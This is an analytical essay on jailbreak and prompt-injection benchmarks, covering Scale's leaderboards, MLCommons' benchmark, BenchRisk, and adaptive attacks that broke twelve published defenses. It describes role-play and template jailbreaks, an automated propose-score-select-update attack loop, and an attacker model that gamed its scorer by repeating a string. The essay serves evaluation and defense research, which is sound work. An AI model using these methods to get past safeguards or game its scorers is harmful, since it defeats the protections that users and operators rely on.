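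The red teamers had practised in their other work mainly on Llama 2 13B Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and Scale tested the last two for the leaderboard. It acknowledges that this could bias the results in either direction. The developers may have trained on the team's earlier attacks, or the team may have learned where these models are weak.

One human annotator rated each response and a second reviewed the rating. If a response seemed highly harmful, three safety specialists judged it independently, and it counted only if all three agreed. The ranking used only these high-harm cases and left out those Scale classed as less serious, such as conspiracy theories and phishing emails.

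Requiring specialists to agree on each violation makes sense when violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of the others adds about 10 false violations and roughly doubles the score. But a real violation goes uncounted if one specialist disagrees. The red teamers who wrote the prompts also graded the responses, so the grading was not independent of the attacks.

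### What the scores could distinguish

Scale published these counts for eight models that developers have since replaced:

| Model | High-harm violations in 1,000 prompts | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 8 ± 8 | 0–16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 10 ± 8 | 2–18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 13 ± 9 | 4–22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14 ± 9 | 5–23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 16 ± 10 | 6–26 |
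| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 20 ± 11 | 9–31 |
| Mistral Large | 37 ± 14 | 23–51 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 67 ± 17 | 50–84 |

Scale does not state a confidence level, but all eight margins match the upper half of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions. The intervals of the first six models all contain the range from 9 to 16 violations. The evidence for ranking these models is therefore weak, although the overlap does not prove that they are equally robust. If all six had the same true violation rate and their counts were independent, a gap of 12 or more violations between the best and the worst would occur by chance about one time in five.

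The set could therefore separate GPT-4o from the first six models, but it could hardly rank those six, even though the prompts were new to their developers. It also couldn't reveal much decay, because its attacks rarely worked on the best models. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on 0.8% of prompts, so its successor could improve by at most 0.8 percentage points. Even if the successor had 3 violations instead of 8, the difference could have been due to chance.

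### What the first-encounter rule protects

A footnote to the launch post gives the full rule. By default, a model is eligible only if this is the first time any of its developer's models has been prompted with the set. Scale AI reserved the right to make exceptions for major launches if it judged the risk of overfitting low. It would show those models in grey, with a note about the risk.

The rule ensures that a developer's first score doesn't reflect training on logs of the same test. The attacks can still be exposed during that test, and the score can still reflect familiarity with similar attacks from elsewhere. The announcement of a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine learning conference, makes the stronger claim that contamination is "impossible by design" if a model has never seen a private benchmark. A hosted model meets that condition only until it is first tested on the benchmark.

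Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each have two models on the published list, probably because Scale tested all the listed models in one round. That would comply with the rule, which limits how often a developer may encounter the prompts. Two models tested together count as one encounter. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, after the months given for the other dated models, so a single round was possible. Scale may instead have used its exception for some models, but the page has no note about overfitting. The company does not explain how it compiled the list.

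OpenAI's GPT-4o had 67 violations and its older GPT-4 Turbo had 20, a difference of about five standard errors. If Scale did test the models together, OpenAI could not have trained either one on these prompts, so exposure cannot explain the difference.

A successor released after the test is harder to deal with. If Scale leaves it out, the board does not cover the model people are using. If Scale includes it with a warning, a low score might reflect training on the logged prompts. Scale wanted the board to measure progress in making models avoid harmful output, and it cannot do that in either case.

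The remaining option is to write new prompts and run them on the old and new models in the same round. Scale planned to refresh its prompt sets several times a year, but a version of Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* last updated in July 2025 shows the same eight counts and no second set of prompts. The current page marks the board as deprecated as of January 2025, and Scale gives no reason. The company kept creating other tests. In *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*, Liu (2025), Scale's head of research, counts 15 new benchmarks in 2025.

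The rule would be unnecessary if the developer could not read the evaluator's prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes pilots in which secure hardware hides the prompts from the developer and the model from the evaluator. If this becomes practical for jailbreak tests, an evaluator could give successive models the same prompts without the developer logging them. Testing only open-weight models on the evaluator's own computers also keeps the prompts out of the developer's logs, but leaves out hosted models.

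### Telling developers which tactics work

Scale also recorded how well each attack tactic worked against each model. It kept these statistics from the public because they could help attackers, but shared them with the developers to help improve the models.

The argument for sharing results by tactic is that they show a developer which kinds of attack to work on. The developer can then direct its own red team to where its model is weakest and train against whole families of attacks. A developer that has only logs must first pick out the test prompts from its other traffic and judge which responses were harmful.

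The same information lowers the value of later tests. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, one example from each family of attacks was enough to block most new versions. Scale's statistics may not include examples, but a developer can find some in its logs or have its red team write them. The developer could then prepare its models for new prompts from the same families.

Sharing the statistics did little more to reduce the value of the 1,000 prompts as a test, since the rule already barred later models from that set. It mainly reduces the value of a replacement set written by the same team with the same tactics. Sharing is therefore reasonable when an evaluator retires a set, provided that the evaluator withholds some attack families for the next one. It benefits users immediately, whereas a private set that never leads to a repair only documents the weakness.

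### FORTRESS and its public half

In June 2025 Scale introduced another jailbreak test, which differs from the first in almost every respect. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) describes 500 public attack prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, and a private set held back to prevent contamination. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard gives a total of just over 1,010 prompts, so the public and private sets are about equal in size.

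Each attack prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains specific harmful content. Three AI models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The average risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers, so a response can count as partly harmful. The score is therefore not an attack success rate and can't be compared with the 2024 violation counts.

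Each attack prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, which helps show whether a model gets a low risk score by refusing too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score on the public prompts, 14.09 out of 100, but also refused 21.8% of the harmless ones. The counterparts are less useful for detecting a filter that blocks known jailbreak tricks. In the paper's example, the harmless prompt keeps the topic but drops the trick, so the filter would let it through.

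Between 24 March and 18 April 2025, the red teamers tried these prompts on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, in roughly equal shares, and revised them until they worked. This made the test much harder than its predecessor, with risk scores from 14 to 78, but developers that hosted their own models could have logged the attacks before the official test began. Knight and colleagues also disclosed their findings and datasets to the developers before release, but did not specify whether the datasets included the private prompts.

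The first-encounter rule could hardly apply to such a test, and the leaderboard lists successive versions of models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The home page of Scale Labs, which hosts the leaderboards, still stated the rule in October 2026.

#### Comparing the two halves

A test with a public and a private half could show directly whether it is losing its value. If developers train on the public prompts, risk scores on that half should fall faster than on the private half. Knight and colleagues promised to publish the private results later, but the leaderboard gives only one risk score per model.

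It is unclear which prompts that score covers. The leaderboard's text mentions both halves, while a caption in the September 2025 version of Scale AI's *Fortress* mentions only the public one. The refusal figures support the leaderboard's text. A percentage of the 500 public prompts must be a multiple of 0.2, as the paper's 21.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is. The leaderboard gives 21.07%, which is not a multiple of 0.2 but matches 213 refusals in 1,011 prompts.

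If the risk scores also average over about 1,011 prompts, the private score follows from the other two:

private score = (1,011 × combined score − 500 × public score) / 511.

| Model | Public (paper) | Combined (leaderboard) | Private (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 12.96 | 11.9 |
| o3 | 17.20 | 16.01 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.30 | 47.18 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.05 | 74.39 | 70.8 |

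All 26 models in the paper have a lower combined score than public score, which implies that their private scores are about 1 to 11 points below their public scores. Training on the public prompts would have had the opposite effect. The private attacks are probably somewhat weaker, so a later comparison would need to use this gap as its baseline rather than assume that the halves are equally difficult.

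Combining the halves into one score can hide a large amount of decay. In October 2026 the best risk score on the board was 5.78. A model that scored 0 on the public half and 11.4 on the private half would get the same result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's calculated private score was 11.9, so the top model could have learned the public prompts and been scarcely more robust than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the rest. There is no evidence that this happened, and the model may simply be much safer. Scale could settle the question by publishing separate scores for the two halves.

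Even separate scores for the two halves would probably underestimate decay, because the same team wrote both, presumably with many of the same tactics. A model that hasn't seen the private prompts may therefore still have seen the types of attack they use.

### Checking a test that nobody can see

Truong, Wang and colleagues use SEAL as one of their case studies in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They object that outside researchers cannot verify its results, examine individual errors or check the claim that models had no earlier exposure to the prompts. The uncertainties about Scale's list of eight models and the FORTRESS scores illustrate this problem.

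Scale's business is another reason to want outside checks. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) point out that a company that sells training data to developers and also ranks their models has a conflict of interest. The company may favour its customers on purpose, but Bansal and Maini think bias could arise even if everyone acts in good faith, because the same annotators may write training data and grade the tests.

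The researchers simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude as the annotators. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. Both annotators then compared the two copies on 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers in 49% of cases, while Claude preferred it in 61%.

The experiment measures taste in ordinary answers, and taste probably matters less when three people must agree that a response is highly harmful. For jailbreak tests, the larger risk may be that a customer buys training data containing attacks similar to those in the private set. Bansal and Maini say they do not see the bias in SEAL's actual rankings. They show OpenAI among Scale's customers, and OpenAI's two models came sixth and last on the jailbreak leaderboard.

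Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its prompts, answer keys and scoring rules. They would publish its design, which covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They follow the example of the SAT, the American college admission test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They add that AI tests need stricter secrecy because a developer's server can store every question, whereas people forget most of them.

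Jailbreak tests need a different division between the content an evaluator keeps secret and the design it publishes. The evaluator should publish the scoring rules because readers need them to interpret a success rate, though Truong and colleagues would keep them secret. A detailed account of the attack tactics would normally count as design, but the evaluator should withhold it because developers could use it to train against whole families of attacks. Scale came close to this division in 2024, when it published its definitions of harm and grading procedure but withheld the breakdown by tactic from the public.

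To confirm that an evaluator followed its published design, someone independent has to see the prompts, the dates on which each developer first received them, and a sample of graded responses. Scale said in 2024 that it planned to have trusted third parties review its work, and Truong and colleagues still describe that review as planned.

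## MLCommons' undisclosed set of known jailbreaks

Scale AI's red teamers wrote new attacks and kept them private. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies, universities and independent researchers, instead collects attacks that others have published and keeps secret which ones it uses. Its jailbreak benchmark extends AILuminate, its safety benchmark, which gives chatbots harmful prompts without jailbreaks. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. About half are a public practice set, and MLCommons keeps the rest private as an official set for its own tests.

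### Three versions in a year

*Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version of the benchmark in October 2025. The researchers rewrote each of 1,200 public AILuminate prompts using a range of known attack tactics, then tested the original and rewritten prompts on 39 open-weight text models. The share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, and no model improved. The researchers did not name the models or the tactics. A few tactics had large effects and the weakest had almost none, so the results depended heavily on which tactics the benchmark included.

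Version 0.7, published in February 2026, addressed that choice with a taxonomy of single-message jailbreaks. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks by how they manipulate a model. The taxonomy has eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and every attack belongs to exactly one mechanism. Maple and colleagues warn that without such a scheme, well-publicised jailbreaks dominate a test, which may then overestimate the robustness of models that have learned to resist little else. Version 0.7 contained no scores, and MLCommons (2026) announced it as groundwork rather than as a benchmark.

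Version 1.0 followed in October 2026 and was the first to name the tested models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers at least one mechanism in each of the eight categories, but not all 17 mechanisms. The consortium chose the attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and invented none itself.

### The resilience gap

Versions 0.5 and 1.0 share a paired design. The evaluator sends a model a plain harmful request, the seed prompt, and then sends the same request rewritten as a jailbreak. One automated judge rates both answers by the same rules. The main result is

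resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain prompts − safe-response rate on the same prompts under attack.

A positive gap means the attacks made the model less safe. In version 1.0, the safe-response rate across all models was 88.92% on plain prompts and 81.35% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The 18.65% attack success rate would be misleading by itself, because the models also gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain prompts.

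The gap is a net figure. If the evaluator matches each attacked prompt with its seed, then

resilience gap = share of pairs that turn from safe to unsafe − share that turn from unsafe to safe.

Suppose 12 of 100 pairs go from safe to unsafe under attack and another 12 go from unsafe to safe. The gap is zero, even though the attacks got past the safeguards 12 times. Goel and colleagues say their benchmark can measure changes in both directions, but version 1.0 reports only the gap.

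MLCommons grades models on their unsafe-response rate, relative to a fixed reference model, and reports the gap separately, because a model with a small gap can still be unsafe. A model that gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts with or without an attack has a gap of zero, but it is less safe in both conditions than a model that goes from 1% to 9%, a gap of 8 points.

### Results of version 1.0

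To choose the seeds, the researchers ran the practice set on 12 models and kept prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two of them, favouring those that most models handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 short, clear prompts for each of 11 types of harm, or 264 in all. The researchers wanted requests that could produce harmful answers but that most models still refused, so that an attack had some safe behaviour to break.

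The researchers applied twelve attacks to these seeds. They scored eleven of the attacks, leaving one out because of a limitation in their automated judge. They tested eight open-weight models, three small and five with more than 31 billion parameters.

| Type of harm | Unsafe answers, plain prompts | Unsafe answers, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
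| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 types | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The attacks removed most of the differences between topics. Without an attack, models handled requests about violent crime far more safely than requests for sexual content, but under attack they failed on both about equally often. The figures without attacks are based on little data, however. With 24 seeds and eight models, there are 192 such answers for each type of harm, so the 1.56% failure rate for violent crimes represents three answers.

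The rate of unsafe answers depended more on the kind of attack than on the topic. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a fixed structure 32.8%. Four other categories, including encodings and direct instructions to override the rules, stayed between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain prompts. A future version with more role-play attacks would produce higher rates for the same models. The published category results would help an outsider notice the change, but not identify the attacks behind it.

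The gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.6 in version 1.0. MLCommons changed the models, seeds, attacks and judge between the two versions, so the drop is not evidence that models have become safer, as the researchers point out.

The judge's error rates are hard to reconcile with these results. When MLCommons checked its judge against 859 human-labelled answers, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would flag about 37.9% of answers even from a model that never gave an unsafe one. Yet the benchmark's overall rate of unsafe answers under attack is 18.65%, and even role-play attacks reached only 35.7%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the labelled answers came from other prompts and partly from other models. Its accuracy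 on the benchmark's answers is unknown. The researchers advise against treating the absolute rates as precise, and withhold each model's results by type of harm until they can give margins of error.

### Why three large models did better under attack

The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average was 7.57, so if every model counts equally, the five large ones averaged roughly zero. Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 all gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain prompts. The researchers offer several explanations and say they cannot distinguish between them from their results.

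The models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, as Huang and colleagues saw with smaller models, but large models should generally be better at this. The judge may also miss harmful answers given in code or an unusual format. Large models are probably more capable of producing such answers, so this error could lower their measured rates in particular.

Alternatively, the models may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever it asks for. They would then sometimes give an unsafe answer to a plain request but refuse the same request inside a familiar role-play template, which would make the gap negative. This would be expected if developers had trained their models on published jailbreaks. It would also fit the change since version 0.5, when none of 39 models did better under attack, because the three that did in version 1.0 appear to be newer than the models tested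 then. But so much else changed between the versions that the comparison is weak evidence.

Refusing familiar jailbreaks is a reasonable defense, and MLCommons expects it to do little harm to legitimate uses. But it doesn't protect against forms of jailbreak the model has never seen, so a model with a negative gap could still have serious weaknesses. An evaluator could put harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates to check whether the model is reacting to the template, which it is if it refuses those requests but answers them in plain form. MLCommons says it may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

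Chance and the choice of attacks may have contributed too. With 264 plain prompts per model, an unsafe-response rate near 11% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a small gap in either direction could be noise. The researchers also tested each attack's settings on three models, two of them small, and kept the most successful settings, which may transfer less well to large models. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight tested models, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated its gap.

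### What the secrecy protects

MLCommons publishes its taxonomy, its scoring rules and an overall result for each model. It withholds the names of the attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code that produces them and the record of which attack it applied to which seed. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine this material under controlled conditions. Under the benchmark's disclosure policy, developers should learn the general mechanism behind a model's failure, but not the test prompts.

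MLCommons' secrecy protects less than Scale's did, because it covers only the individual prompts. Developers can read about the attack families in the same papers as MLCommons and train on published examples of each one. Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that one example from a family can be enough to block most new versions.

Because the set is secret, a developer can't concentrate on the eleven attacks the benchmark uses. To be confident of a good score, it would have to defend against most published attacks. This would benefit users, since many attackers presumably copy published methods. The benchmark can therefore remain a fair test of resistance to known jailbreaks even if developers prepare for it thoroughly. It can't show how a model fares against unpublished ones, and MLCommons describes it only as a test of known techniques.

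The seeds are less well protected, since all 264 come from the public practice set. Training on the seeds and training on the attacks can push the gap in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 19% | 8 |
| After training on the plain seeds | 1% | 15% | 14 |
| After training on published attacks | 11% | 9% | −2 |

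Both kinds of training make the model safer on this test, but one makes it look more fragile, while the other makes it look as if attacks make it safer. Anyone using the gap to track decay therefore needs both underlying rates. Goel and colleagues had said that version 1.0 would use hidden prompts. MLCommons now plans to draw the seeds for version 1.1 from its official set, which would solve the problem of public seeds but not the problem of published attacks.

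The consortium's own procedures may also have exposed some of the attacks. For version 0.5, Goel and colleagues described the attacks privately to the owners of the tested models. If version 1.0 reuses any of them, those owners had months to prepare. Outsiders cannot check for reuse because both attack lists are secret.

The attacks could also have reached model developers through shared staff. The contributors to version 1.0 include employees of Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and Google made two of the eight tested models. One member organisation, which the paper does not name, has reviewed the attack code. None of this is evidence that anyone passed test material to a model team. No DeepSeek or Moonshot AI employees are listed as contributors, yet those companies' models also had negative gaps. A public record of who has seen the attacks, and when, would make it easier to determine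 whether they leaked this way.

### Keeping prompts from the developer

MLCommons left closed models out of version 1.0 partly because it could not control what their developers would do with the prompts. Those models' terms of service may also forbid adversarial testing. MLCommons chose its open-weight models from those hosted by Together AI, a cloud company. Together AI then receives the prompts instead of the models' developers, so the prompts' secrecy still depends on what Together AI retains.

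The benchmark leaves out closed models, so it doesn't cover many of the most widely used systems. Developers often protect these systems with guard classifiers, which MLCommons expects to make a system more resilient than the model alone. But open-weight models are better for measuring decay because a downloaded copy does not change, whereas the developer of a closed model may withdraw or alter an old version. MLCommons can therefore test an old open-weight model on new attacks years later, alongside its successor. That would provide the comparison with fresh attacks that a single secret set cannot.

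Scale accepts that developers of closed models will see its prompts, so its first-encounter rule restricts later scores. Other methods are meant to stop developers from seeing or keeping the prompts.

The simplest is a zero-retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete each prompt and answer once the model has replied. Like any such contract, it is hard for the evaluator to check. An exception for abuse monitoring would be a serious loophole, because such monitoring looks for jailbreaks.

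*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of testing on outside servers. The owners of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark that tests how efficiently AI systems acquire new skills, allow a "semi-private" set to run on servers they don't control and take steps to ensure that developers neither log nor view it. McGregor and colleagues expected this arrangement to provide evidence only over time.

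Running a test in a secure enclave would rely less on promises, because an enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the prompts through the model, rates the answers and releases only the scores.
2. The hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, and both sides check it.
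3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the prompts, each encrypted so that only this program can open them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the scores and deletes everything else.

OpenMined's pilots are evidence that two parties can complete a test of this kind. Finding out whether this kind of testing keeps a private jailbreak set useful for longer would require repeated tests on successive models. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data could in principle hide both sides' material without special hardware, but they add so much computation that they are hard to use with large models.

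Enclaves also have practical limits. Both sides must trust the hardware's manufacturer, and a large model may need many chips working together. The judge has to run inside the enclave. Any guard classifiers do too, or the evaluator will be testing a different system from the one people use. The developer can't see which prompts succeeded, so the evaluator has to disclose something about them to help it repair the model, which exposes part of the set.

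An enclave would let MLCommons test closed models without handing over the rewritten prompts. It would not hide attack families that are already public, so the method would be more valuable to an evaluator with unpublished attacks.

### How BenchRisk scores longevity

A developer that never sees the test prompts can still learn from its scores. If it can rerun the test without limit, it can change its system, check whether the score improves and keep the changes that work. BenchRisk, a scoring system developed by McGregor and colleagues, lists unlimited reruns among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. The team reviewed 26 benchmarks and collected 196 countermeasures. One of the five qualities they score is longevity, or how well a benchmark keeps its value over time.

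Each problem has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. Its risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. A countermeasure reduces either factor by a set fraction, and the benchmark earns points equal to the risk it removes. For unlimited reruns, the severity is 0.8, so the initial risk is also 0.8. AILuminate restricts tests on demand, which BenchRisk treats as reducing the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is

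0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24,

and AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points, which the researchers round to 0.6. They add up the points for each quality and convert them to a scale from 0 to 100.

Keeping the judge secret also helps protect the test. A developer with a copy of AILuminate's judge could run it on their own model's answers, block every answer it would mark as unsafe, and get a perfect score. The jailbreak benchmark withholds its judge's component models and instructions for a similar reason.

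AILuminate scored 75 for longevity and the private version of ARC-AGI scored 52. The other 24 benchmarks all scored 28 or less, and 20 of them scored 11 or less. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the academic norm of publishing data so that others can replicate the results.

These scores are structured expert opinion, not measurements of how long benchmarks last. Nobody has observed that restricting reruns reduces the likelihood of the problem by 70%. Five of the researchers separately assessed the same benchmark and agreed only moderately. Several of them had worked on AILuminate, and they compiled much of their initial list of problems while developing it and its predecessor. They acknowledge that this probably favours the benchmarks they examined first.

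McGregor and colleagues tried to validate the longevity scores by checking how quickly AI systems surpassed human performance on seven benchmarks. Only the private ARC-AGI set had a high longevity score, and progress on it was comparatively slow between 2019 and mid-2024. They call the sample "far too small" for conclusions and say a proper test will require more long-lived benchmarks. ARC-AGI may have lasted because its puzzles were unusually hard for the systems of the time rather than because its owners kept them private.

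ARC-AGI's history also suggests that limiting reruns may only slow the problem. Each developer had limited attempts, but the competitions produced about 10,000 evaluations in total over four years, and the benchmark's creators suspect that it is now overfit.

The jailbreak benchmark was not among the 26. AILuminate's 75 should not be applied to it, because AILuminate has a private official set, while version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark combines public seeds with published attacks. MLCommons plans to offer jailbreak testing as a service, and Goel and colleagues recommend using the results to decide whether a new model is ready for release. Developers would then have good reason to run the test often and adjust their models to the results. To keep the scores informative, MLCommons would have to limit the number of runs or keep replacing the attacks, perhaps with automatically generated prompts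 such as those of Jailbreak Distillation.

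## Testing with attackers that adapt instead of fixed prompts

An evaluator who replaces leaked prompts by hand has to keep writing new ones, and a developer can start learning each batch as soon as it reaches the developer's servers. The evaluator can instead use an attacker that adapts its attacks to the defense under test. The attacker may be a person, a search program or a language model trained for the task. A developer can't pass such a test by memorising old prompts, because the attacker tries others when those fail.

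### How an adaptive attacker works

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as repetitions of the same four steps.

1. Propose. The attacker writes one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score. It runs them against the defended system and rates how close each one came to the goal.
3. Select. It keeps the most promising candidates.
4. Update. It uses these, and the system's responses to them, to decide what to try next.

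The researchers built three automated attackers on this pattern. In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier candidates after reading how the target responded, and a second model scores each result from 1 to 10. These scores can show progress before the first success, which a plain record of success or failure can't. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker model gets five tries per session, and the researchers then adjust its weights to favour whatever scored well. The third attack uses gradients, calculated inside the target model, to choose replacement words. The researchers consider gradient methods still unreliable.

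An adaptive attacker optimises whatever the scorer measures. Against one defense, the reinforcement learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which was not meaningful evidence against the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Optimisation tends to find the scorer's mistakes, which a fixed set of prompts triggers only by accident, so an adaptive test needs a more reliable scorer than a fixed test does.

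### Twelve defenses retested

The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, chose 12 published defenses of four types. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text around the untrusted material. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

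The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. The search attack raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% to 96% on AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection against agents that use simulated email, calendars and similar tools. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, although Data Sentinel was originally reported to miss almost no attacks.

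Nasr and colleagues also ran a standard attack template from AgentDojo against the defenses they tested on that benchmark. The search attack could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
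| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so an evaluator who had only the template could have reported a perfect result for any of the seven defenses on this model.

The gap between template and search doesn't measure decay, because it compares a single published template with a search that had hundreds of tries. The search rarely needed all of them, though. When it succeeded, it took a median of 13 queries on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini.

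The search also worked better when the attacker model knew about the defense. Against MELON on an open Llama model, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defense and in 95% with a full description of it. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement learning attacker did badly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into a reliable attack, so the defense would have scored well if the test had stopped early.

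Some of the defenses helped. Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than sampling noise would explain with 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would break this model as well. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a filter can always lower the attack success rate by blocking more of everything. With PIGuard on, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

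The study is better evidence about how researchers test defenses than about what defenses can achieve. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, and warn that the rates may not be comparable across defenses. They also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted data, because injections are guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit only a limited range of tasks, but their exclusion means the 12 failures do not show that every kind of defense fails.

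### People compared with programs

Nasr and colleagues also recruited more than 500 people for an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search attack covered, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario that the search attempted once. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. One committed person was therefore about as good as the search. The crowd did better, probably because it was large and its members had different ideas. The researchers expect several independent runs of the search to narrow the gap.

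The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defense in such a contest. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter probably did not make the model easier to attack. Participants earned more points for shorter prompts, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to submit many shortened versions of it, and each one that still worked raised the rate. An automated attacker can follow the same rules for every model, which makes its success rate easier to interpret.

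### The agent-hijacking exercise of January 2025

A US government exercise had already produced a similar gap with attacks written by people. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published on 17 January 2025, describes the exercise, which was run by staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute. They tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than the previous version had.

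CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which they were not designed for.

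The red teamers' 81% success rate is in one respect more impressive than the rates Nasr and colleagues achieved. Their search could revise its attack hundreds of times for each scenario, while the red teamers' attack had to work on tasks that weren't used to develop it. A real attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask also needs an attack that works on unseen tasks.

The 70-point difference still can't be attributed entirely to decay, because the old attacks were general and the new ones came from two government teams working on one model. The red teamers might also have raised the success rate on the previous version of Claude if they had spent as much effort on it. To find out how much of the new version's apparent improvement was real, CAISI would have had to run the same exercise on both versions.

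The exercise also tested the effect of repeated attempts. For five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the attacks must have failed nearly every time on some tasks. Evaluators who want to know the success rate over many attempts need to measure it directly, because they can't predict it from a single-attempt average across different tasks.

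### Do attackers learn, or just try more often?

An adaptive attacker has more chances than a fixed prompt and can learn from its failures. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured these two effects separately in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password or approving a scientific paper it should reject. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier answers. The defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones, as if someone had opened a new session for each try.

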